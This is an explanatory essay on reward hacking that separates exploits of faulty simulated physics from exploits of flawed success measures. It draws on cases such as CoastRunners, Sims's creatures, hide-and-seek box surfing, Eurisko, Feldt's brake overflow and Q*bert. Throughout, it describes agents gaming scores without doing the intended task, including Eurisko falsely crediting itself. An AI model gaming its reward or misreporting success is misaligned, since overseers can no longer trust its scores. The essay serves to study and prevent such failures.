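# Exploiting faulty simulated physics versus exploiting how success is measured

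## The two kinds of exploit and how to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning and artificial evolution improve an agent's behaviour by trial and error. The agent, which may be a robot, a simulated creature or a player in a video game, acts for a while. A program scores the result, and the training process changes the agent in whatever way raises the score. Sometimes the score rises even though the agent hasn't done the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome.

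An agent may exploit an error in the simulated physics that lets it do something impossible in reality, or a flaw in the measure of success that gives it credit for something worthless. A common view is that exploits of faulty physics stop working when the agent leaves the simulator, while exploits of a faulty measure keep working because real-world measures of success are imperfect too.

In 2019 Code Bullet, a programmer who posts videos of such experiments, tried to train a simulated two-legged figure to walk. Instead, the figure hooked its legs together and slid along the ground on its side. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna compiled, attributes this to a quirk in Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games. One leg passed into the other, which solid legs cannot do, and "phantom forces" pushed the figure along.

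The best-known case of a bad measure comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race, and most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent to score points, assuming that the score would reflect the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, knocking them over as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored, on average, 20 percent more than human players, with the game's physics working normally.

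### Policy, dynamics, recorded score, intended outcome

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It takes in what the agent observes, such as joint angles or the pixels on a screen, and outputs a motor command or a key press. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning and artificial evolution both produce this behaviour without anyone writing it by hand. Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers after each batch of attempts so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Artificial evolution keeps a population of policies, copies the high scorers with small random changes and drops the rest.

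The *dynamics* are the rules by which the world, real or simulated, changes in response to actions, such as how far a box slides when pushed with a given force. The *recorded score* is the number that the training process receives, called reward in reinforcement learning and fitness in evolution. For a legged robot, it might be the distance the robot covers before it falls, an example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The *intended outcome* is what the designers wanted to happen in the world, regardless of the recorded score.

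Only the recorded score feeds back into training, so walking with a good stride and moving with interlocked legs count the same if both cover ten metres.

A *dynamics exploit* is behaviour that scores highly only because the simulated world behaves differently from the real one. A *measurement exploit* is behaviour that scores highly because something senses, scores or reports success wrongly, even where the physics is right. Both can occur in the task of pushing a part into a tight hole. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, lets solid bodies overlap very slightly and makes contact a little springy to keep its equations smooth. This is harmless for many tasks, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a simulated part may slide into place where the real one would bind. A policy that depends on this slack has found a dynamics exploit. The monograph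 also describes a faulty *success checker* (the program, sensor or person that decides whether a task was done) that credits any insertion reaching the right depth, including one that would not hold in a real fixture. A policy that produces such loose insertions to get the credit has found a measurement exploit, which better contact physics would not remove.

Measurement has several stages, starting with sensing, and each can fail on its own. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a story, based on a single tweet, about a man who connected a neural network to his Roomba vacuum cleaner. He rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors, hoping the Roomba would learn to avoid furniture. It learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. The collisions were real, not simulated, but the sensors didn't detect them.

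The scoring rule can be wrong even when the sensing is perfect. CoastRunners is one example, and Krakovna and colleagues describe another, in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The rule rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which was measured accurately. Flipping the red block upside down was easier than lifting it onto the blue one, so the arm flipped it.

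Last, the result has to reach the training process intact. An entry in the same list describes Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of high-value items. Rewarding an author for good work is a sensible rule, but the record of authorship was false. There is no sharp line between faults like this and *reward tampering*, which is interference with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

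### The replacement test

One can classify an exploit by correcting either the simulated physics or the measure of success, leaving the other unchanged, and checking whether the high score survives. With correct physics, the walker's solid legs cannot overlap, so the phantom forces vanish and the figure lies on the ground, scoring almost nothing. The boat's physics needs no correction, but if finishing position replaces points as the measure of success, a boat that circles in a lagoon comes last.

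Whether a simulation is faithful depends on the world in which the policy is supposed to work. For CoastRunners that world is the game itself, including its reappearing targets. For a designer training a real speedboat, the same targets would count as bad physics, because real targets don't reappear after being hit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that with a different layout of targets, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably never have learned to circle, so nobody can judge a reward rule apart from its environment. That is true, but CoastRunners is still an exploit of how success is measured, since every such exploit needs a world in which the rule can reward the wrong thing. The test is whether the simulated physics or the reward rule misrepresents what the designers cared about.

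Roboticists already run partial versions of this test. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful simulated attempts with a smaller time step, tighter numerical tolerances or altered contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds. This takes little effort and catches numerical artefacts. It can't reveal that the engine leaves out a physical effect, since both runs leave it out, and it doesn't test the success checker. The monograph suggests checking the physics more fully by sending identical commands to the simulator and the real machine and comparing the responses. It also suggests auditing the checker's verdicts against what physically happened.

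The walker is still hard to classify. A strict judge of walking would reject a sideways slide even inside the simulator, so the walker would lose its score under either a faithful measure or faithful physics. This leaves open whether to replace the measure or the physics first.

### The gap as a sum

A little arithmetic settles the order. It is a device for explanation, not a result from the literature. Take one trained policy and write down three numbers on a common scale:

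- S, its recorded score under simulated dynamics;
- R, its recorded score under real dynamics, with the same measure;
- V, the true value, to the designers, of what it does under real dynamics.

The gap between recorded and true performance then splits in two:

S − V = (S − R) + (R − V)

The two R's cancel, so the equation holds for any policy. The difference S − R is the part of the score that depended on false physics, and R − V is the part that the measure awards wrongly even when the physics is real. Invented numbers illustrate each kind of exploit on its own.

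| Invented policy | S | R | V | S − R | R − V | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics exploit | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Measurement exploit | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An exploit of faulty simulated physics loses most of its score in the real world, so anyone who reads the score will notice. Reading the score won't expose an exploit of how success is measured, because that exploit keeps its full score even though it is useless.

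The order of the brackets matters. Suppose the walker scores 10 in simulation and 0 in reality, and its slide has no value to a designer who wants walking. If we replace the physics first, the whole gap of 10 falls under dynamics. If we replace the measure first, while the walker is still in the simulator, the score drops from 10 to 0 and the whole gap falls under measurement. Both sums are correct, but we replace the physics first because we want to know what survives in the real world, where no walker could collect those 10 points by overlapping its legs.

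The total can also be small when the two parts are large but have opposite signs. This can happen when a simulator is too harsh. If S = 10, R = 13 and V = 9, the brackets are −3 and 4, so the total is only 1.

Published theory has close relatives of each part. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the reward used in training. That is R − V with the sign reversed, and their definition has no separate term for physics. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, do treat both. They study policies that train inside a *learned simulator*, a neural network trained to predict how the world responds to actions, while a second learned model supplies the reward. Extending a line of results that began with Kearns and Singh's "simulation lemma" of 2002, they prove that the difference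 between a policy's true return and its imagined return is at most

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew is the largest error the reward model makes at any step, and ε_dyn is the largest error in predicting the next state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The three L's limit how sharply the next state (L_f), the reward (L_r) and the policy's action (L_π) can change when their inputs change. The proof requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1.

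With γ = 0.9, L_f = L_r = 1 and a policy that takes the same action everywhere (L_π = 0), each unit of reward error can reduce the return by up to 10, and each unit of dynamics error by up to 90. Dynamics errors can have a larger effect because a wrong state feeds into the next prediction and the errors compound, while a reward error only recurs at each step.

The formula gives only an upper bound, usually a very loose one, so it doesn't show that bad physics is nine times as dangerous as a bad measure. Timor and colleagues checked 525 test set-ups, and the bound held in all of them, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual difference. Its assumptions also fit collisions poorly, because contact makes real motion change abruptly. And a single bug anywhere in the simulator makes the worst-case error large, even if a policy never comes near it. The sum above is cruder and can't be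 used to predict anything about a policy in advance, but it is exact for the policy being examined.

### Three things that might carry over

When people say that an exploit does or does not carry over to the real world, they may mean the learned behaviour, the flaw, or the tendency of optimisation to find flaws, and one of these may carry over when another does not.

A learned exploit can still do harm where it no longer earns any reward. If the walker's policy were loaded into a real two-legged robot, it might well keep commanding the legs into each other, and the motors would still turn. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) warn in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that relies on modelling errors can damage the robot that runs it.

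The common view is most plausible when applied to the flaw itself. A quirk in Box2D's physics exists only in Box2D, but a rule that rewards hitting targets has the same flaw wherever someone uses it. A new agent trained from scratch on a real boat could discover that flaw without ever having seen the game. However, moving to reality often changes the measure as well. A simulated checker can read an object's exact position from the computer's memory, while on a real workbench a camera has to estimate that position and has faults of its own. The move may therefore remove the old measurement flaw and introduce a new one.

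The training method itself tends to find flaws, and Muratore and colleagues explain part of the reason mathematically. They consider a designer who samples a number of simulators, with slightly different masses, friction and so on, and picks the policy with the best average score across them. On average, the chosen policy's score is at least as high as the best performance truly attainable, and any excess is an overestimate, which they call the simulation optimisation bias. This holds even if the simulators' errors are unbiased, too high as often as too low.

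The same inequality holds in a small example where two policies are each truly worth 5, and the simulator's score for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher score is 6 three times out of four, and it averages 5.5. With ten such policies, the highest score is 6 in all but about one case in a thousand. Choosing the policy with the highest score therefore favors policies that the simulator overestimates. A noisy measure of success would inflate the winner's score in the same way, even if the simulated physics were accurate.

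So a dynamics exploit can fail to carry over as a flaw while the process that found it carries over completely.

### How published classifications draw the line

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers in artificial evolution and sorted them into four groups. In one group, "misspecified fitness functions", evolution exposes a difference between what the experimenters asked for and what they thought they were asking for. In another, "unintended debugging", it exploits bugs in software or hardware that nobody knew about. The first group often corresponds to exploiting how success is measured and the second to exploiting faulty physics, though a bug can also be in something other than the physics.

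One of the debugging stories comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, which held a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved player began opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. By the replacement test, this is a measurement exploit. There is no false physics to replace, since the player had to win the actual tournament and its opponents really did crash, but a recorded win no longer indicated good play.

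Dharna and colleagues present 26 newer anecdotes and divide reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", partly because it can depend on how the researchers chose to repair the fault. Their environment group is broader than dynamics exploits but includes some pure ones. For example, in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, seekers rode on top of boxes and steered them towards the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even with nothing under their feet.

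The group also includes agents trained to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents moved their troops outside the area where they could control them, and the game's built-in player took over and fought well. StarCraft's rules were correct and the troops did win, but the score credited the agents for the built-in player's fighting.

The word "environment" is also confusing. Wang and colleagues use "environment-level" exploitation to mean rewritten tests, altered logs and deceptive camera angles, all of which are measurement exploits as defined here. Other authors treat simulator faults separately. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes environmental bugs as one of six categories of reward hacking, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as different failures with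 different checks.

The closest match is in *Physical AI*, which divides the *reality gap*, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in the real world, into four parts. In a dynamics gap, the simulator computes the wrong consequences of an action. In an objective gap, success in simulation is not real success. The other two, an observation gap (the simulated sensors differ from the real ones) and a distribution gap (training never covered the objects or situations that the robot meets), can make a policy fail even if it exploits nothing. This scheme counts faulty measures as part of the reality gap, which is in tension with the idea that they pass from simulation to reality unnoticed. The monograph's typical symptom of an objective gap is an episode that counts as a success in simulation but fails on the real robot. Whether anyone notices the failure depends on who or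 what checks the real result.

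## Karl Sims's virtual creatures: free energy from bad physics, and falling instead of walking

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at Thinking Machines Corporation, evolved simulated animals made of rectangular blocks. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows them swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a green cube. Most of the finished creatures moved by ordinary means, but early runs had produced some that exploited faulty physics and others that exploited how success was measured. Lehman and colleagues describe how these exploits worked.

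Each creature grew from genes that described its blocks, the joints between them, and a small neural network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. Sims's program usually tested 300 creatures per generation, for about ten seconds of simulated time each, and bred the next generation from the best-scoring fifth. Evolution could therefore raise the score by changing a creature's shape as well as its neural network, and several of the exploits below depend on changes in shape.

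### Twitching swimmers

Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion in short time steps. The method assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step, which is nearly true of slow motion, but in fast motion the errors can accumulate. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The errors gave them energy that their muscles had not supplied, and they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

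A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its speed, and ω how fast it oscillates, in radians per second (about 6.3 radians make one full cycle). The spring pulls it back with acceleration −ω²x. With a time step h, Euler's method gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy of the weight, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula produces two cross terms, +hω²xv and −hω²xv, which cancel and leave

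new E = (1 + ω²h²) × E

A real frictionless spring keeps its energy constant, but the simulated one gains a little at every step, wherever it is in its swing. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a spring oscillating at 1 radian per second gains about 1 percent more energy in a second, too little to notice. At 10 radians per second, the energy grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a second, and at 30, roughly five cycles a second, by a factor of about 5,500.

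Water resists movement, so a swimmer also loses energy. If drag slows the weight with an acceleration of −cv, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − ch + ω²h² on average, so it grows only when ω²h is larger than c. For c = 0.25 and the same step, the threshold is 5 radians per second. Slower movements lose energy, as they would in real water, while faster ones gain it. Sims's swimmers were much more complicated than a weight on a spring, but this is why a fast twitch could gain energy when a slow stroke did not.

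The size of the twitching parts may have mattered too. In Sims's published system, a joint's strength depended on the cross-section of one of the two blocks it connected, whichever was larger. A small flipper on a big body therefore had a strong joint and very little mass, so it could shake quickly.

Halving the time step in the spring example cuts the one-second gain at 10 radians per second from 2.7 to about 1.65, but doubles the computation. A better formula helps more. Sims's published system used a Runge-Kutta method that samples the acceleration several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the error is large.

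The jumpers exploited a different fault, in the code that handled collisions. When a creature struck the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. In reality, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the blow alone can't lift the body as a whole. Sims corrected this fault too, and the later creatures moved according to the laws of physics.

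### Falling instead of walking

On land, Sims scored creatures by their average ground velocity over a ten-second life, hoping they would evolve legs or move like snakes. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some somersaulted, which carried them further.

The measure rewarded height. When a uniform column of height H topples without sliding, its centre moves sideways by about H/2. Over ten seconds, a column ten metres tall averages 0.5 metres per second without using a muscle, and a column twice as tall averages twice that speed. The energy comes from the starting pose, since each test began with the creature already upright and the score did not count the energy needed to raise it.

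Sims built none of these creatures as robots, so the replacement test has to be a thought experiment. Under correct physics, the twitching swimmer would have only its muscles to drive it and would lose its extra speed, so its false score depends on the simulated dynamics (S − R in the earlier sum). The falling column would keep its score, because real gravity would pull it down in much the same way. Its false score depends on the measure instead (R − V).

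To stop the falling, Sims changed the test rather than gravity. Before scoring began, the program ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, so a column was already lying flat when scoring started. In the contest for the cube, Sims also made each creature start behind a slanting plane, so that taller ones had to begin further back and could not win by toppling onto the cube.

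Fixing the physics would not have stopped creatures from falling instead of walking, since a Runge-Kutta method only computes a column's fall more accurately. Changing the measure of success would not have stopped creatures from exploiting physics errors either. Sims's published measure for swimming already rewarded distance from the starting point, to discourage circling, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, to discourage relying on one initial push. A swimmer with a steady supply of free energy could meet both conditions.

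### Krcah's jumpers: two measures, both exploited

Peter Krcah later bred creatures on a different simulator to jump as high as possible. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

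Krcah then changed the score to the height gained by the block that started closest to the ground. This removed the original loophole, because a tower's base never rises. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as the body turned over. Lehman and colleagues report no repair for this second loophole.

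The tower and the pole both exploit the measurement. A real tower also has a high centre of gravity, and the foot of a real pole also rises when the pole tips over, although a real pole might bend or break. Krcah's mistake was to track a single block chosen at the start. One of the measures Sims had used for jumping took the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment and used the maximum as the score. Under that rule, the tower scores zero, and the pole scores only the gap that its kick opens beneath its whole body. But the rule would still have rewarded the creatures that struck their own corners together, because every part of them did leave the simulated ground.

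*Genetic Robots*, a programmer's account of evolving simple machines, describes a similar start. The first result was a tall stick that fell over, and adjusting the goals in detail led to other kinds of cheating. The account recommends ignoring the first part of a machine's life, which deals with the falling stick, and varying unimportant parameters, such as gravity, from one generation to the next. A stick falls whether gravity is strong or weak, so varying gravity doesn't solve that problem, but it does make machines less likely to depend on one exact setting of the physics.

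### Cheney's soft robots: a body that chose its own time step

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes soft robots that evolved in a simulator that adjusted its accuracy to the body it was simulating. The robots were made of small cubes, up to 1,000 in the standard version. Some cubes swelled and shrank in a regular rhythm, like muscle, and others were passive, either soft or stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten of these cycles.

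To save computing time, the simulator set its time step according to the number of cells in a robot's body. Bodies with more cells got shorter steps because they were assumed to be less stable. Lehman and colleagues report that robots evolved with only a few cells, and that the resulting long step let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells upward to correct the overlap, and these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

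The push was free energy because the cell had done no work to get into the ground. If an engine treats the ground as a stiff spring, a cell that appears at depth d receives energy proportional to d², as though it had compressed the spring by that amount. In an invented example, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 0.1 millimetres in a step of 0.1 milliseconds, and 1 millimetre in a step ten times longer. A robot that lengthened the step this much by shedding cells might therefore gain a hundred times as much energy from the push.

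To repair the simulation, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells penetrated the ground less. They did not change the measure, distance travelled, which is a reasonable score for a moving robot. Bouncing can be a legitimate gait. The published results of Cheney and colleagues include one called Jitter, in which a robot moves by bouncing its back section up and down. Telling such a gait from the exploit requires checking where the energy comes from.

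### Hide-and-seek: an exploit that the opponents learned to block

Reinforcement learning produces the same mixture of exploits as the artificial evolution used by Sims, Krcah and Cheney. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At each moment, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but were not rewarded directly for doing so.

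After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no new strategies after that, but by 380 million games the seekers had started to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter.

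This box surfing required only the rule that let agents push themselves along while off the ground, not a numerical error. When a seeker gripped the box beneath it and pushed itself along, the box moved too. MuJoCo could calculate the resulting motion correctly, but no real agent can propel a box across the floor by standing on it and pulling. The measure of success was also sound, because the seekers did end up seeing the hiders.

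Nobody fixed the physics during training. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, though teams of one or two often didn't have enough time. The flaw therefore shaped the behaviour of both teams. The hiders' precaution against surfing would be useless if boxes couldn't be surfed.

Packt Hub's summary of the project's surprises lists two more exploits of the physics. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, apparently by forcing them through the walls. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward. The summary also lists an exploit of the measure: in rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. This kept them hidden, which earned the reward, but the game was no longer being played. Baker and colleagues' final rules penalised agents 10 points for straying too far outside the play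 area. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, remarked that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### Contact errors in current robot benchmarks

Simulators still model contact between objects poorly. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks for comparing robot policies. In one run, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond physics step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

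The auditors traced such ejections to collision detection in PhysX, the benchmark's physics engine. A fixed threshold made the engine treat some very small triangles as having no area, and thin basket walls contain triangles that small. The engine then calculated that the can was about 2 centimetres inside the wall when the two weren't touching, and removed the whole false overlap in one 4-millisecond step. Moving 21.5 millimetres (the median overlap) in that time takes a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, close to the measured change in the can's velocity of 4.36 metres per second. The can at 22 metres per second was an extreme case.

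The usual numerical precautions don't help here. A shorter time step reduces Euler's error, but it also makes an engine that clears a false overlap in one step move the object faster. Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in 300 resting positions without a robot. PhysX threw it out of 91 percent of them. Repeating the contact calculation more often left the rate at 90 percent and nearly doubled the median exit speed. *Physical AI*'s advice to replay successful attempts with tighter numerical tolerances might miss the cause of a fault like this one. A smaller threshold in the collision code removed the fault. MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over several steps, threw the can out of only 5 percent of the positions.

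This fault mostly makes good runs fail, and nothing in the audit suggests that a policy had learned to exploit it. It also affects the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object. In the can task, 16 of 22 failed demonstrations contained an ejection, and 13 of the 22 succeeded when the auditors replayed them with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart. On the five tasks where the fault was most common, LingBot-VA succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts with the original engine and in 98 of 100 new attempts with the repaired one. If the repaired engine stands in for reality, S − R is −9, so the bad physics made the policy look worse than it was. The fault can also change how policies rank. Across five policies, the repaired engine gave the same ranking as tests on a real robot, while the original put a different policy first.

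Some successful attempts also included an ejection, because a can that flies up may land back in the basket. LingBot-VA had 19 such successes on the five tasks, and 10 of them became failures when the auditors replayed the same actions with the limit on. In the main evaluation, however, the policy succeeded in only 19 of 59 attempts with an ejection, compared with 98 percent of attempts without one. Training on this score would therefore tend to teach a policy to avoid the fault, whereas Cheney's robots travelled further by triggering theirs.

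## Aircraft braking, carbon molecules and Q*bert: cases that fit neither side neatly

Sims could repair the physics and the measure of success separately, because one part of the program moved the creatures and another scored the movement. Other cases are harder to classify. In Feldt's aircraft brake and Punch's carbon molecules, a single calculation served as both physics and measure. In Q\*bert and StarCraft II, the agent was meant to work only inside the game.

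### A braking force that rolled over to zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, used artificial evolution to write programs that bring landing aircraft to a stop. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and the program sets the braking force on the drums. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once and stopped even heavy bombers.

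Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over like a car's odometer, and the simulator sometimes registered the force as zero. Zero force put no strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the programs earned a perfect score.

Lehman and colleagues set the story on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) describes a runway system. A program set the brake pressure once for every ten metres of cable. The simulator calculated the aircraft's position, speed, deceleration and forces, and the scoring code turned these values into penalties. The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, as close as possible to a target distance. The force on the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons,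 the pilot could not feel more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, and the hook had its own limit, which depended on the aircraft's mass and speed.

The most energetic aircraft in Feldt's tests carried 88.1 million joules, so stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least about 263 kilonewtons (88.1 million ÷ 335). An aircraft with no force acting on it doesn't stop, and under the 1998 rules a program that let it overrun received at least 80 percent of the maximum penalty for that requirement. Yet the 1997 programs apparently stopped their aircraft. The enormous force may have stopped the simulated aircraft while the false zero reached only the strain figures, or the 1997 scoring may have been more lenient about overruns. It isn't clear from the published accounts which explanation is right.

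The classification depends on what the zero affected. If it reached only the strain figures, the fault resembles the Roomba's missing rear bumpers, in that something violent happened and the instruments did not record it. If the zero also governed the aircraft's motion, the simulated physics itself was wrong.

Under the replacement test, this is still fairly clearly a dynamics exploit. On a real runway, such a force could break the cable or injure the pilot, and an independent gauge would register it, so the high score would disappear. But this classification assumes that the faulty calculation exists only in the simulator. If engineers reused the same code to process readings from a real gauge, the system could report zero strain even if the cable had broken, and the fault would then be in the measure.

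Designers could also have caught this exploit inside the simulator by checking that the force on the aircraft, added up over its stopping distance, accounts for the energy it loses. A heavy bomber that stops with a recorded force of zero fails that check.

Feldt doesn't mention the overflow in the 1998 paper, and the results suggest that the fault was gone by then. Feldt ran the evolution 80 times, each with 1,000 programs over 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. On average, these programs met all the requirements in 87 percent of the tests. The best managed 96 percent and the worst 64 percent, far from near-perfection in the first few generations.

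The experiment was meant to produce programs that fail on different landings, so that a vote among three of them could override one program's mistake. Voting does not protect against a fault in the simulator, because every program evolved under the same fault. Feldt calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" for this reason.

In a follow-up, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) examined 400 evolved programs to see which requirements were hard to meet. None exceeded the cable's limit, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Nothing indicates that the overflow was still present, but a simulator that turned very large forces into zero could have produced the same result and misled the engineers.

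### Carbon atoms in one place

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. An evolutionary algorithm generated positions for the atoms, the model calculated the energy of each arrangement, and lower energy earned a better score.

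According to Lehman and colleagues, the winning arrangement put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't covered that case. The physicists patched the model to keep atoms apart. Evolution then found another arrangement with an excellent score that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

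It may seem odd that a well-tested model could have such a large hole. Lehman and colleagues don't give the formula, but the Buckingham potential, an old and widely used formula for the energy of two atoms, has a similar one. If r is the distance between the atoms, scaled so that they settle at r = 1, one version of it is

E = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶

The first term pushes the atoms apart and the second pulls them together. At r = 1 the energy is −1, the lowest value at any ordinary distance. Halving that distance raises the energy to about +275, which is realistic because real atoms resist being squeezed. At still shorter distances the formula becomes unrealistic, because the repulsion can never exceed e¹², about 163,000, while the attraction grows without limit. At r = 0.1 the energy is about −1.95 million, a far better score than any real molecule could get.

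Physicists can use such a formula for years without trouble. Two simulated atoms that start apart would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1,700 units to reach the false region, and at ordinary temperatures they never do. But an evolutionary search doesn't have to move atoms along a path, so it can propose positions on the far side of the barrier. The model's good record in ordinary use was therefore weak evidence that it would be reliable as a score.

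Punch's case is harder to classify than Feldt's because the experiment had no separate scoring code. If we describe the measure as "low energy", the model is a simulated world, and the whole false score comes from bad physics (S − R in the earlier sum), because real carbon atoms crowded together would have an enormous energy. If we describe the measure as "whatever number this model returns", there are no simulated events to correct, and the whole false score comes from the measure (R − V). The same correction to the model removes the gap under either description, so no experiment could tell the two apart.

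One way to decide is to ask whether the quantity has a real value outside the program. Carbon atoms have an energy and cables carry a force, whatever a computer calculates. An attempt to build Punch's molecule would fail for physical reasons, so the case belongs with the dynamics exploits when the question is what carries over to reality.

Lehman and colleagues place Punch's carbon molecules among the misspecified fitness functions and Feldt's overflow among the bugs, although in both cases a physical formula returned a falsely good number. They discuss Punch's case alongside a lens system that an evolutionary algorithm designed. It performed twice as well as the best earlier designs and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A more accurate model of light would not have made the lens thinner, so the fault seems to lie entirely in the specification,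 which set no sensible limit on thickness.

### A level that never ended

Q\*bert is a video game from the early 1980s in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used artificial evolution to train policies on the Atari home console version, and the policies exploited two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the character lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but didn't take away a life, so the policy could repeat the trick until time ran out.

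The second bug was new to the researchers. If the character completed the first level in a certain sequence, the game didn't move on to the next one. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly while the character wandered about. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's own counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times, so the million must have come from a separate running total.

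The trick was unreliable. The researchers ran the same policy 30 times from different starting conditions, and 22 games ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, so the other eight must have averaged close to a million. Two more five-hour training runs of the same method averaged only 16,673 and 5,137. A competing method, trained for the same time, averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 in its three runs. The first method looks about 13 times better than its competitor if we compare the means of the three runs, but only about three times better if we compare the medians. Researchers use Atari games to compare training methods, and the lucky discovery of one bug changed this comparison by a factor of about four.

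As with CoastRunners, the policy was supposed to work in the game itself, so S − R is zero. Whether the behaviour counts as an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. It doesn't if they wanted points, but if they wanted skilful play or a fair comparison of training methods, the score overstates the policy's success and the fault lies in the measure.

The original arcade version of Q\*bert could also be treated as the real game, with the Atari version as an imperfect copy. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade machine would do the same, according to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*. This was an opinion rather than a test result. If he is right, the exploit would disappear on transfer to the arcade machine, just as a creature's free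 energy would disappear outside its simulator. The same bug can therefore be described either way, depending on which version is the target.

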